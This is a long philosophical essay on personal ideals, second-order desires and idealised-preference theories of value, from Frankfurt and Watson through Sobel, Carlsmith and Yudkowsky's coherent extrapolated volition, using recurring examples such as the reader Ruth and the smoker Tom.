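An observer who only counted doses would find no difference between these people. But if each were offered a cure, the unwilling addict would take it, the willing addict would refuse, and the wanton would do whatever he most wanted to do that day. An ideal can therefore affect what someone does even if he never manages to resist the drug.

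This account doesn't require the ideal to be good. Frankfurt says that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, or with no thought of morality, because they are just preferences. On his view, an ideal can go beyond what moves a person to act, as it does for the unwilling addict, but it is still something the person wants. Caplan, who grants that people often wish they had different preferences, could accept most of this.

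### A smoker ranks his own preferences

In 1974 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey brought a similar idea into decision theory. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) credits him with the first formal illustration, a heavy smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. In Jeffrey's theory people rank propositions, and "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is itself a proposition, so the smoker can rank it too.

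Tom, an invented smoker, can smoke or abstain, and he can prefer to do either. That makes four combinations. Suppose he scores them like this:

| What Tom does | What he prefers to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | Abstain | 10 |
| Smokes | Smoke | 6 |
| Abstains | Smoke | 2 |
| Smokes | Abstain | 0 |

Tom prefers to smoke tonight. While he has that preference, smoking is worth 6 to him and abstaining 2, so he smokes. If he preferred to abstain, he would abstain, and that would be worth 10 to him. He would be 4 points better off, so he wishes he preferred to abstain.

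Tom can act on his taste for smoking and also wish he didn't have it, without contradicting himself, because he thinks smoking is better only while he has a smoker's tastes. If he thought smoking was better whatever his tastes were, he would be pleased with his preference for it, because it gets him what he prefers.

His scores give him no reason to put out tonight's cigarette, because going without while he still wants one is third on his list. They do give him a reason to take a course that would change what he wants, as long as the burden of taking it is less than 4 points.

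Comfort and health might explain all of this, since cravings and a smoker's cough are both unpleasant. But suppose another smoker, Nadia, would rather smoke reluctantly than gladly. She rates smoking at 5 if she prefers to abstain and at only 4 if she prefers to smoke. She gets the same cigarette and cough either way, and smoking reluctantly is probably less pleasant. Unless she expects the reluctance to help her quit later, she seems to care for its own sake which preference she has. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula for menus has no obvious place for this.

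Ji offers a model in which people care about the act of choosing. In this model, to prefer a preference is to prefer behaving as if one had it, which is closer to conduct than anything Frankfurt had in mind. The value of choosing x from a menu A is

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

where v scores the options according to the preference the chooser thinks she should ideally have, and r(A) is the option on the menu with which she compares her choice. Suppose an alcoholic thinks he should prefer coffee to beer, and gives coffee 5 and beer 2. If he compares his choice with the worst thing available, then choosing coffee when he could have had beer is worth 5 − 2 = 3. Taking coffee when there is nothing else is worth 5 − 5 = 0. He can be proud of the coffee only if he turned down a beer. If he compares his choice with the best thing available, choosing coffee is always worth 0 and choosing beer over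 coffee is worth −3, so he can feel guilty but never proud.

As long as the menu stays the same, the alcoholic subtracts the same amount whatever he picks, so, as Ji points out, an observer can't distinguish a preference about preferences from an ordinary one. If the app offers Ruth the same two kinds of story every night and she starts choosing the reporting, an observer can't tell from her clicks whether she is following an ideal or has come to like reporting.

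In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen made the broader complaint that economists give a person one ranking of her options and expect it to represent her interests, her welfare, her idea of what she should do and her actual choices. Anyone who has no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", he wrote in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces. He proposed that people can also rank the rankings themselves, and called the result a meta-ranking. Ruth, for example, could rank gossip, a crossword and reporting in six ways without ties. She can order those six rankings by how much she would like to have each one, or by how public-spirited each one is. Her present ranking might come last on the first list and third on the second.

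Someone who accepts an ideal may have several ways of fitting it in with her other preferences. Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, apply to preferences a theory that logicians developed for changes of belief. Suppose Ruth ranks gossip above the crossword and the crossword above reporting, and then accepts that reporting belongs above gossip. If she keeps both of her old rankings, her preferences form a circle. If she keeps only gossip above the crossword, she ranks reporting first, then gossip, then the crossword. If she keeps only the crossword above reporting, she ranks the crossword first, then reporting, then gossip, and may read as little about housing as before.

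Haret and Wallner prove that such revisions, if they obey a few coherence rules, look as though the person had ranked her old comparisons and kept the ones she cared about most. This is close to Sen's idea. But they stipulate that the new preference must take priority, so their theory can't explain why Ruth should put her ideal ahead of her taste for gossip.

### Why a desire about a desire should speak for the person

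In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked what gives Frankfurt's second-order volitions their authority. The unwilling addict craves the drug, wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to win. Watson replied that this second-order desire is simply one more desire, and that adding it to the conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". The addict might not care whether it wins, which would make him a wanton about his second-order desires.

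Watson can ask the same question about a third-order desire, so it doesn't help to reply that the addict does care because he also wants his second-order desire to win. Suppose that Tom wants to smoke and wants that desire to stop moving him. He then suspects that his wish to quit is just fussiness he picked up from his colleagues, and he wants to be rid of it. If the highest-order desire always determines what a person really wants, Tom is now really content to smoke, though a fourth-order desire could change that again.

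Frankfurt had seen this problem. He accepted that the series has no theoretical limit, and suggested that common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from continuing it for ever. He also thought that a person could end it non-arbitrarily by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires. His example is a man who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. The man has decided that there are no further questions to ask about this, and his commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders.

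Watson objected that if a decisive commitment is only a refusal to form desires of a still higher order, it is arbitrary and doesn't explain why the desire is especially the man's own. If the commitment does explain this, then orders of desire are irrelevant, because the man can commit himself directly to working without first forming a desire about his desire to work.

Frankfurt returned to the problem in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), which Smith and Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Desires and Beliefs*, cite as developing his idea further. He compares a person reflecting on her desires to someone checking a sum. She can check it again, then check her checking, and logic sets no limit on how long she can continue. But she has a good reason to stop if she is sure of the answer and expects more checking only to confirm it. Similarly, a person identifies with a desire wholeheartedly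 when she has no reservations about siding with it and believes that more reflection would not change her mind. She may still feel the opposing desire, as a dieter feels hungry, but she is no longer undecided about which desire she supports.

This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but it explains authority less well, because a sum has a right answer and a desire, on Frankfurt's view, need not have one. It is hard to say what a wholehearted person is confident about, except that she would go on wanting the same thing.

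She may also be wholehearted for bad reasons. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions to be content, might have second-order volitions that work perfectly well. If they do, Frankfurt has no obvious way to explain what is wrong with how they came to have them. Watson admits that his own theory has the same difficulty. The psychologist Keith Stanovich makes a similar point in a passage quoted in *Stanovich on CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He compares people who revise their desires to sailors who repair a boat at sea, standing on some planks, which may be rotten, while they mend the others.

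### Ideals as judgements of worth

Watson noticed that "what she most wants" can mean what a person desires most strongly or what she values most. He explains the difference by contrasting Plato with David Hume. A person might make a decision by scoring each possible outcome and then working out which action has the best prospects. For Hume, reason estimates the probabilities and does the arithmetic, but the scores come from desire. Plato, with whom Watson agrees on this point, holds that reason also sets the scores, because part of its role is to judge what is good.

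Watson thinks that people can desire things they see no value in. For example, a mother may have a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, or a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The mother sees nothing good in drowning the child, not even a slight good that other considerations outweigh. More often, he says, people see some value in what they desire, but desire it more strongly than that value justifies. Ruth's taste for gossip is probably like this.

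A value, in Watson's sense, is also different from an attitude someone grew up with. A woman whose parents taught her that divorce is always wrong may still feel a strong aversion to it after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. She may even say "divorce is wicked" and feel guilty. Watson counts the aversion as independent of her judgement, as hunger is. If Ruth's wish to read serious journalism were only a guilty habit learned from her parents, it would not be an ideal in his sense, even if it sounded like one.

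Watson holds that a person's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, when calm and not deceiving herself, as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He admits that few people have a worked-out plan for such a life, but thinks everyone has some long-term aims and principles they would defend.

He also thinks that Frankfurt has the order of explanation backwards. People usually start by asking which course of action is most worth taking, and rarely by inspecting their desires and picking the one they want to act on. If Ruth decides that the city's housing budget is worth understanding, her reasons for reading about it are also reasons for wanting her interest in it to move her to act. She then has a second-order volition because of her judgement about housing.

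This allows Watson to answer the question he put to Frankfurt. A person can reject one of her values only by relying on others that she keeps. If she rejected all of them at once, she would have no standpoint from which to judge anything. Her values as a whole therefore represent her own standpoint in a way that no single desire could.

But people don't always feel estranged from what they do against their judgement. Ruth might think the housing report is more worth reading, but open the divorce story instead and thoroughly enjoy it, without feeling that the choice wasn't hers. Watson later conceded, in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), that someone can fully embrace a course of action without judging it best.

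Frankfurt and Watson also disagree about people who wish to be worse than they are. A young lawyer might think ruthlessness is a vice but still wish he were ruthless. On Frankfurt's account, he can identify with his few ruthless impulses by wanting them to move him to act. David Lewis later equated valuing with desiring to desire, which implies that the lawyer values ruthlessness. On Watson's account, the lawyer's wish conflicts with his ideals. Watson seems closer to ordinary speech here, because most people would hesitate to call the wish an ideal. But the lawyer might well describe a ruthless man if asked who he would like to be.

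Whether Watson's ideals go beyond desire depends on what "desire" means. He mostly uses the word for appetites and passions, and people can value things that none of their appetites or passions favour. He says that they often form values about options they had not previously desired. But he also holds that to value something is partly to want it, in a broad sense of "want", and that if someone were never inclined to act on a supposed value, even in the right circumstances, that would be evidence that she didn't hold it. Ruth can therefore judge that the housing report is worth reading before she feels any wish to read it, which Frankfurt's account doesn't allow. But if the judgement never moved her, even on a quiet Saturday with nothing else to read, Watson would doubt that it was one of her values.

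A follower of Hume would reply that Ruth's judgement comes from an older desire, such as a desire to be a good citizen. One can often suggest such a desire, but if the only evidence for it is the judgement itself, it does little to explain why she made that judgement.

### Choosing the option one rates lower

If judgements of worth can move people without first becoming preferences, we would expect people sometimes to choose one thing while preferring another. Sen thought they do. He distinguished self-interest and sympathy, both of which affect a person's own welfare, from commitment, which can lead her to do what she thinks is right even though she would rather do something else. The philosopher Daniel Hausman disagrees, because he understands a preference as a ranking that takes account of everything a person thinks relevant, including her promises. On his view, someone who gives up a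 pleasant day to keep a promise prefers, all things considered, to keep it.

Messerli and Reuter, in *Decisions Against Preferences*, tried to settle this by experiment. Most of their 115 participants read a story in which they had agreed to help either an acquaintance or a colleague, depending on the version, move some furniture. The next morning is warm and sunny, and friends invite them to spend the day at a lake. Each participant rated the value of both options from 0 to 10, all things considered, and then said which they would choose. A control group rated and chose between a beach holiday and a city trip, with no promise involved.

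Of those who said they would move the furniture, about 31 per cent had rated the lake higher. The control group's pattern of answers differed significantly. Messerli and Reuter worried that some people had rated the lake for its pleasures alone, so they repeated the experiment with 98 people who first read that valuing something means weighing all its good and bad sides. This time, 37 per cent of those who chose to help an acquaintance had rated the lake higher, as had 26 per cent of those who chose to help a colleague.

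Messerli and Reuter take this as evidence for Sen, but Hausman has a fairly easy reply. The new instructions explained valuing with the example of a trip to Europe, whose good and bad sides included relaxation, exciting food, jet lag and missing an important meeting, but nothing like a broken promise. Someone who followed the example could have left the promise out of the rating and considered it only when deciding what to do. The lake option also mentioned telling the other person "that I cannot come", without mentioning a promise. Messerli and Reuter think that stronger wording would have produced even more choices against preference. It might equally have lowered people's ratings of the lake and brought them into line with their choices.

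Participants in these experiments only said what they would do; they didn't have to do it. They also didn't say whether they thought it possible to choose against one's own preferences. Messerli and Reuter inferred this from the gap between ratings and choices. Still, a good number of people gave one answer about what an option was worth and another about what they would do, which is the sort of difference that Sen accused economists of ignoring.

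A man who helps a friend move furniture while wishing he were at the lake is in much the same position as Tom when he abstains but still wants a cigarette. The man has done what he thinks he should, so he regrets nothing he did. He may still be dissatisfied, because he would like to be the kind of friend who is happy to help.

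## The view that the ideal is what a better-informed self would want

The man who gave up his day at the lake wishes he were happier to help. He might stop wishing this if he learned that people who never mind being asked are asked far more often, and that he would hate this. Or he might wish it more if he learned that he would start to enjoy such mornings after two or three of them. Idealising subjectivists think that what he would want if he knew these things determines what is valuable for him.

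Idealising subjectivists think a person's own attitudes make things good for her. Sobel (2009) says in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that the right sort of desire must ground the facts about her good, not merely track them. Suppose a fully informed Ruth would want to read the housing report. Someone who believes in objective values could accept this and say she would want to read it because she would see that it was worth reading. An idealising subjectivist says it is worth reading, for her, because she would want to read it.

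### From Mill's judges to Railton's adviser

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and proposed identifying the better ones by asking people who knew both. Sobel restates the test for a single person. If she is fully acquainted with two options and, moral considerations aside, prefers one for its own sake, that option does more for her well-being, whatever its other features.

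Mill's judges were ordinary people with wide experience, so his test is easy to apply, but counterexamples are also easy to find. Ruth has read plenty of gossip and a fair amount of reporting, and she still goes back to the gossip. Mill thought people who gave up the higher pleasures had usually lost the capacity for them first. That may be true of some people, but it lets him disqualify any judge who disagrees with him.

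Henry Sidgwick asked instead what the person herself would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what it would be like to get what she desired. Ruth may know that the housing report is forty pages long and explains why rents have gone up, yet have no idea how it would feel to follow a council debate and see who was bluffing.

Richard Brandt turned the forecast into a procedure a person could begin to carry out. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) he described "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, at times when they could affect what she wants. He called a desire rational if it would survive this process. Suppose Ruth wants to read serious journalism mainly because her father used to mock people who didn't. If the wish would fade once she had brought this fact to mind vividly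 and often enough, Brandt would call it irrational. He would say the same of her taste for gossip if it would fade under the same process.

Ten years later David Lewis asked what a person would value if she could imagine the options as fully as possible. He equated valuing with desiring to desire, so his test yields second-order desires, but those of a better-informed person. Sobel notes that Lewis requires accurate powers of imagination rather than knowledge of every truth.

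All these versions have the same structure. Let I be a procedure that improves a person P, and let W stand for the set of things that someone wants. Then

x is valuable for P if and only if, and because, x is in W(I(P)).

Brandt takes the procedure I to be repeated and vivid exposure to the facts. Lewis takes it to be full imaginative acquaintance, and his W contains what the improved person desires to desire. If the procedure changed nothing, the formula would return what P already wants. The result depends almost entirely on the choice of procedure, because a different one could give Ruth different wants, and so a different good.

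Peter Railton revised this formula in 1986 because an improved person no longer needs what the original person needs. A lost tourist needs a map, for example, but would have no use for one if he knew everything. Railton imagines Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton gives him a fully informed counterpart, Lonnie-Plus, who would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead, given that he might have to take Lonnie's place. In Railton's version, something is good for P if the improved P would want the actual P to want or pursue it.

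*Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (Jurjako, 2026) retells an example from Michael Smith that shows why this matters. A man loses so badly at squash that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A calm and rational version of him would walk over and shake the winner's hand. If the real man did the same, he would be close enough to hit the winner while still furious. A rational adviser who took his temper into account would tell him to leave the court politely.

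Railton's adviser is therefore not the same as an ideal self. A fully informed Ruth might find housing budgets fascinating and still advise the actual Ruth to stop worrying about them, since the actual Ruth is tired and needs to ring her sister.

### Watches and ice cream

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks what entitles a subjectivist to improve anyone's desires at all. He compares desires to a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge the battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and there would be no such reason to maintain the watch.

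Enoch presents subjectivists with a dilemma. If Ruth's desires merely detect what is good for her, it makes sense to improve them, but subjectivism is false. If her desires make things good for her, there is nothing for them to get right, and it is unclear why she should need better ones.

A subjectivist might answer that appealing to informed desires leads to more sensible conclusions about what is good for someone. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be miserable. Hardly anyone thinks the marriage would be good for her. Enoch accepts for the sake of argument that a theory based on informed desires gets such cases right, but he thinks it needs some further rationale, because anyone can adjust a theory until it fits the cases. As he understands it, subjectivism was attractive because it connected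 a person's good to the person as she is. He therefore thinks subjectivists should start from actual desires, which leads to conclusions that almost nobody can accept.

Sobel replies that informed desires do have something to get right, namely what the options are like. He imagines a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours, keep her equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case the first spoonful tastes of toothpaste. They can run the test double-blind so that nobody steers it towards a favourite. These precautions are meant to ensure that she responds to the flavours themselves, and the testers need not think that there is one she ought to like.

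Sobel thinks the same holds for larger choices. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants a marriage that she falsely imagines. In a sense she doesn't want the marriage she would actually have, because she would stop wanting it if she knew what it would be like. A subjectivist who gives more weight to desires that respond to their real objects is only taking desire seriously.

Sobel also rejects the suggestion that informed desires are too remote from the actual person. If someone would love butter pecan ice cream once he tried it, then it already suits him, even though he has no desire for it now. Visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and it would be strange for a visitor to refuse their advice on the grounds that the resulting desires would not be her own. Subjectivists are also accused of rigging the procedure to get the answers they like. Sobel replies that nobody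 can say much about what a fully informed person would want, so someone who wanted to rig the result would have picked a more predictable method.

Enoch disagreed in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. One difficulty for Sobel is that a person at an ice-cream tasting presumably already wanted a flavour she would enjoy. She learns from the tasting how to get it, but her basic desires don't change. Similarly, in Bernard Williams's well-known case, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to drink from a glass that contains petrol. He needs to know what is in the glass, but he doesn't need new desires. Donald Hubin has built a theory on this point. In his theory, a person's actual intrinsic desires determine her good, and her disappointment on getting something is a sign that she never had an intrinsic desire for it.

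Sobel answers that Enoch can't use Hubin's theory against him, because Enoch also asks Hubin why intrinsic desires should count for more than others. This is a fair reply to Enoch, but it doesn't show that the informed-desire theory is better than Hubin's. The two theories differ when information creates a desire that serves no earlier one. If Ruth spent a month among people who follow local politics and came to care about housing for its own sake, Sobel could count this as something good for her that she hadn't wanted. Hubin would have to find an earlier desire that the new one serves or say that her good had changed.

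Even if Sobel is right, he has justified only one kind of improvement, which is giving Ruth an accurate idea of the housing report and the divorce story. He has given no reason to make her calmer, more patient or more consistent, because a patient person doesn't necessarily know more about either than a restless one does. Arneson's requirement that a person deliberate calmly needs some other defence.

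Jurjako answers the watch example differently in an earlier book, *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2024). He points out that people often think of colour as a property of objects, but that, on one respectable view, to be red is to look red to normal observers in normal light. Even if colour depends on observers in this way, someone who sees a car under orange light has good reason to wait for daylight before she says what colour it is. She is waiting for conditions in which how the car looks to her counts towards what colour it is, rather than checking her eyes against a fact that is independent of how things look.

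This shows that Enoch's choice is not exhaustive, because people can sensibly improve the conditions of a response even when the response itself makes something true. People broadly agree that daylight is the right light for judging colours, and Jurjako suggests this is because colour vision is most reliable for recognising mates and food by day. But there is no such agreement about when to consult Ruth. She likes gossip at eleven at night and reporting on a quiet Saturday morning, and the theory doesn't specify which of these is the right time to ask her.

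### Lives that no single mind can compare

Four philosophers, including Sobel in 1994 and Connie Rosati in 1995, doubted that anyone could have the perfect forecast that Sidgwick described. In Sobel's example, a person would have to know what each of her possible first kisses was like to learn which she would prefer. But once she had experienced a few, she could no longer experience another as someone who had never been kissed.

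Whole lives raise the same difficulty. Part of what it is like to live in a village one has never thought of leaving is not knowing what one is missing. A woman who had spent thirty years as a diplomat could move to the village, but she couldn't live that life unless she first forgot the embassy, and then she couldn't compare the two lives. If she remembered the embassy and only read about the village, she couldn't predict how living there would feel.

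Rosati also worried about who would be doing the comparing. A person's character partly determines what she can appreciate. An impatient person may have to become patient to understand from within what a patient life is like, and by the time she has absorbed every life open to her, she may have little in common with the person who started. The actual person can then ask why that stranger's preferences should determine her good. In a later paper Rosati proposed, in Sobel's summary, that idealised desires count only if they arise under conditions that the person herself finds authoritative when she is sober and aware. This gives the actual Ruth a say in which improved Ruth to listen to, and it makes the theory rely on an attitude she holds now.

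Sobel has since become more hopeful about answering the 1994 objection. In a review that shares the title of Sobel's 2016 book, *From Valuing to Value*, Bramble calls the objection the most serious one raised against subjectivism in thirty years, and describes two replies that now tempt Sobel. The first is that no single mind needs to hold every life, because a person could compare possible futures two at a time and would not need to compare every pair. The second is to judge each life separately, by how far it satisfies the preferences the person has in it. A life might score 74 per cent, for example, without being compared with any other.

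Bramble is unconvinced by either. He doubts that paired comparisons would add up to a detailed ranking, and a simple example supports him. Suppose one version of Ruth knows all about a life in local politics and a life in Lisbon, and prefers politics. A second knows about Lisbon and a life near her sister, and prefers Lisbon. A third knows about the life near her sister and the life in politics, and prefers the one near her sister. These preferences form a cycle of the kind that Houthakker's axiom forbids, yet no version of Ruth has made a mistake, because each has learned different things and become a slightly different person.

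The percentage score avoids the circularity, but it favours lives in which people want little. Someone who wants only a warm room and a radio, and has them, scores 100. Bramble also questions how well informed a person's preferences about her own life can be if she knows almost nothing of the lives she might have had. People came to this view because they thought preferences needed to be informed.

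### A self the size of a galaxy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith long treated idealising subjectivism as his best guess about value, but came to think that it couldn't provide what many people want from it. They want a standard that each person can be wrong about, without having to believe in values that exist independently of everyone. Carlsmith thinks that the view looks more modest than it is because people introduce it with cases like the gin and the petrol. In one of his own, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a robot with no feelings. Alfred only needs to learn a fact, but no single fact will help a person whose desires conflict, or who wishes she lacked a desire she has. The improvement procedure has to make such a person's values coherent without a correct answer to guide it.

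If a machine's goal of making paperclips were written into a particular part of its program, engineers could make the machine cleverer and check that the goal stayed the same. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such part. Their values are mixed up with their habits and beliefs, so nobody can require a good procedure to leave their values unchanged. According to the theory, their values are whatever the procedure produces.

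He then takes "full information" literally. No human brain could hold all the relevant facts, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain as big as a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him its favourite world, in which light bounces in intricate patterns among countless microscopic machines. It can't explain why this is good, except that it is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz. It thinks the patterns are probably not conscious. The real Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing on grass, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be an appalling mistake.

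Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that created it, but this doesn't settle whether he should trust it, because brainwashed people also agree with the results of their brainwashing. He gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist knows that if she read it, she would become an egoist and be glad she had read it. One could say that the novel gives its readers insight or that it corrupts them, and defenders of the theory need to settle which before they can decide whether her better-informed self has read it.

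Carlsmith asks what determines the procedure I in the formula. A theorist might choose it without regard to P's attitudes, or choose the one P actually favours, or the one an improved P would favour.

Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that suits everyone, because someone who had it could learn nothing more from the world. Carlsmith thinks it is still not enough. The order in which a person learns things may affect what she ends up wanting, just as meeting one friend rather than another can lead someone to a different city and different books. It is also odd to ask what an ant would want if it knew everything, and odder to give the answer any authority over the ant. And a person who knows every fact may still have to choose between conflicting desires. A theorist can help her by adding calm, empathy or a vivid imagination to the procedure, but would then have to explain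 why it is better to decide when calm than when agitated, which is a judgement of value.

Suppose, then, that Ruth's own attitudes determine how her improved self reflects. If she trusts calm reflection, her improved self reflects calmly. But she may be as divided about procedures as she is about newspapers, trusting what she thinks on Saturdays because she is clear-headed then, and what she thinks late at night because she is more honest. Even if she isn't divided, the theory gives her views about procedures authority over all her other attitudes, and Carlsmith asks why they should have it. Watson had asked Frankfurt much the same question about higher-order desires. The theory also implies that Ruth can't be wrong about the procedure, although she might well change her mind about it if she learned that it would lead her to stop caring about her sister.

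The remaining option is to let an improved Ruth choose. But the theorist must first say how to improve her, and answering "in the way an improved Ruth would choose" is circular. One way out is to accept any procedure that Ruth would choose after undergoing it, but far too many procedures pass this test. Someone who brainwashed her into loving paperclips, for example, could also make her grateful for the brainwashing. Ruth might add checks, such as having ten copies of herself spend a thousand years on each step, but this leaves open why she should use ten copies rather than a hundred, and who would check the copies.

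Idealising subjectivists can hope that all reasonable procedures give roughly the same result. They can also tolerate some vagueness, since some people are bald even though nobody can say how many hairs make the difference. Carlsmith takes this seriously, noting that none of his plausible improved selves wants to eat as many bricks as possible, so he would be making a mistake if he devoted his life to that. Similarly, every plausible version of Ruth might want her to avoid petrol and keep in touch with her sister, even if they disagreed about Lisbon. That agreement would be useful, but the versions tend to disagree where she most needs advice.

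Betting that the procedures will converge is safe only for someone with no firm values. One reader replied to Carlsmith that some people think they can't lose this bet, because if the procedures don't converge then no outcome is better than any other. But a committed altruist who hands herself over to a procedure she barely understands may lose something she now thinks worth fighting for.

Carlsmith's last worry is that the view makes people passive. On a simple version, a person should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed. If she is already fully informed, she should do whatever she would do in exactly her situation, so she could wait forever for an answer that depends on her own decision. Versions based on desires don't have quite this problem, because desires can arise without any decision. But a person who always tries to conform to some better version of herself never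 decides anything for herself, and neither does the better version if it is also trying to conform.

Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their ideals by choosing, rather than only discovering them. One of his friends was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self. On his view, idealised selves are advisers, and a person can decide how far to trust each one.

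This is a sensible way to use them, but it gives up most of the original theory. If Ruth is entitled to reject what her improved self wants, then W(I(P)) is one more fact for her to consider and doesn't determine what is valuable for her.

A less ambitious idealisation might keep more of its authority. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, defends one that he finds in Adam Smith's account of moral judgement. People want approval, and in time they want to deserve it. A child whose mother praises him for his brother's drawing will probably find the praise unsatisfying eventually, because she has the facts wrong. Later he may discount her praise for his own drawings too, because she is his mother. He learns to imagine a spectator who knows the facts and has no stake in the matter. Each improvement corrects a fault that people have already noticed in real judges, so the spectator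 doesn't need superhuman intelligence.

Ben-Moshe writes about right and wrong, and what is good for one person may work differently. But Ruth could take a similar approach and discount only the wishes she has when she is exhausted or showing off, because she knows from experience that she regrets acting on them. Ben-Moshe acknowledges that his account builds on a commitment to impartiality that people already have. Ruth's approach would likewise build on her present views about when she is at her best, which are close to being an ideal of herself.

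The philosopher Dale Dorsey has complained that both critics and defenders overlook how different the roles of idealisation can be. The arguments so far support his complaint, since giving someone an accurate idea of her options is fairly easy to defend on subjectivist grounds, but changing her character requires some view about which changes are improvements.

### Becoming more the people we wished we were

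Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had defended people's ideals against Hanson on the Extropians list, combined both kinds of improvement a year later in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which considers what goal to give an artificial intelligence powerful enough to remake the world. He didn't want its programmers to impose their own values on everyone for ever, or the machine to grant people's requests literally. If someone asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, and the diamond is in box B, a helpful machine gives him box B.

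Yudkowsky extended this example to all of humanity. He thought the machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It should act where the resulting wishes agree, extrapolating and interpreting them as people would wish. He wanted it to need much less agreement to hold back than to act.

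The first two conditions can apply to a person who has no ideals. To work out what Ruth would want if she knew more, the machine needs her present desires and the missing facts. She may come to want many things she doesn't want now, even if she has no picture of a better Ruth.

Unlike the others, the third condition applies only to people who have an ideal of themselves, because the machine can't make Ruth more like the person she wishes she were if she has no such wish. Suppose that Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts know the same facts about the drug. If the machine makes each of them more like the man he wishes he were, it removes the unwilling addict's craving and leaves the willing addict's alone. It can't work out this difference from the facts or from what the two men do. The procedure therefore needs a further input, so that I(P) becomes I(P, S), where S is the self that P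 would now like to be.

Yudkowsky's proposal therefore gives a reason to care whether people hold ideals beyond what they choose. Someone who thought ideals were mostly talk would want to delete the third condition, or at least stop the machine from adopting goals that people only pretend to have, but someone who thought ideals were desires about desires could keep the condition and tell the machine to look for those desires.

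The order of the steps can also change the result. Suppose Ruth wishes she loved careful reporting only because she wrongly thinks it would make her a better voter. If the machine first gives her the facts, she loses the wish, and the third condition leaves her tastes as they were. If it first makes her the person she wishes she were, she loves reporting. She then learns that it doesn't affect her vote, but keeps reading it because she enjoys it.

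| Order of the steps | What happens first | What happens next | Where she ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, then ideal | She learns that reading won't change her vote and loses the wish | There is no wish to act on | She prefers gossip |
| Ideal, then knowledge | She comes to love reporting | She learns that it won't change her vote and doesn't mind | She prefers reporting |

Both procedures use the same facts and the same wish, and the Ruth who results from either may be content with how she got there. Giving her the facts first seems natural because her wish rests on a mistake. But always putting information first could lead people to drop some ideals too early, since some may be hard to assess until a person has begun to live by them.

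Yudkowsky foresaw some of these problems and named them. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, or how many ways they could go, "muddle" is how much they contradict each other, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain them to her as she is now. Galaxy Joe's mirrors would score very high for distance. Yudkowsky's remedy was for the machine to leave a matter alone when it finds too much spread or muddle. That is a reasonable policy for a machine, but Ruth still has to decide how to spend the evening, and the policy doesn't tell her which of her possible selves is right.

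Other writers have tried to avoid the extrapolation. In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested "coherent aggregated volition", which would combine people's present values into something compact and consistent without guessing what improved people would want. This makes the machine's task clearer, but it also keeps any present mistakes that don't cancel out when the values are combined. In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared Yudkowsky's proposal with telling a machine to do whatever is morally right. Like the owner of Enoch's watch, that machine would have an independent fact to track, but if there are no such facts it would have nothing to find.

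In a later account, on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky described the proposal as a long-term goal, too complicated for the first advanced AI systems. He also reworded the conditions, so that people are now imagined to know everything the machine knows, to have considered every argument, and to know themselves perfectly, with more self-control or more power to change themselves. The list no longer mentions the person we wished we were. But someone who can change her own character still has to want it to be one way rather than another, and from knowing herself perfectly she learns only what she is already like.

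## The view that people can aim at values they do not yet have

Ruth has only a rough picture of the reader she would like to be. She has never loved careful reporting, so she doesn't know what a reader who loves it gets out of it. If a machine turned her into exactly the person she pictures, she might still miss whatever makes reporting worth loving.

The philosopher Agnes Callard, who disagreed with Hanson about hidden motives, thinks people can have good reasons to pursue things they understand poorly. Her main example is a music class. In his *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, Katsafanas (2019) calls two of the students Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and doesn't care whether he comes to like music. Jane also wants a good grade, but she would turn down any shortcut that didn't help her to value music for its own sake, which she doesn't yet do. She promises herself chocolate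 if she listens a bit longer, and she can't explain to her own satisfaction what she expects to get out of the class.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adds that such a student might pinch herself to stay awake, or arrange to meet a friend at the symphony so she can't back out and see a film instead. People who already love music don't need to do these things.

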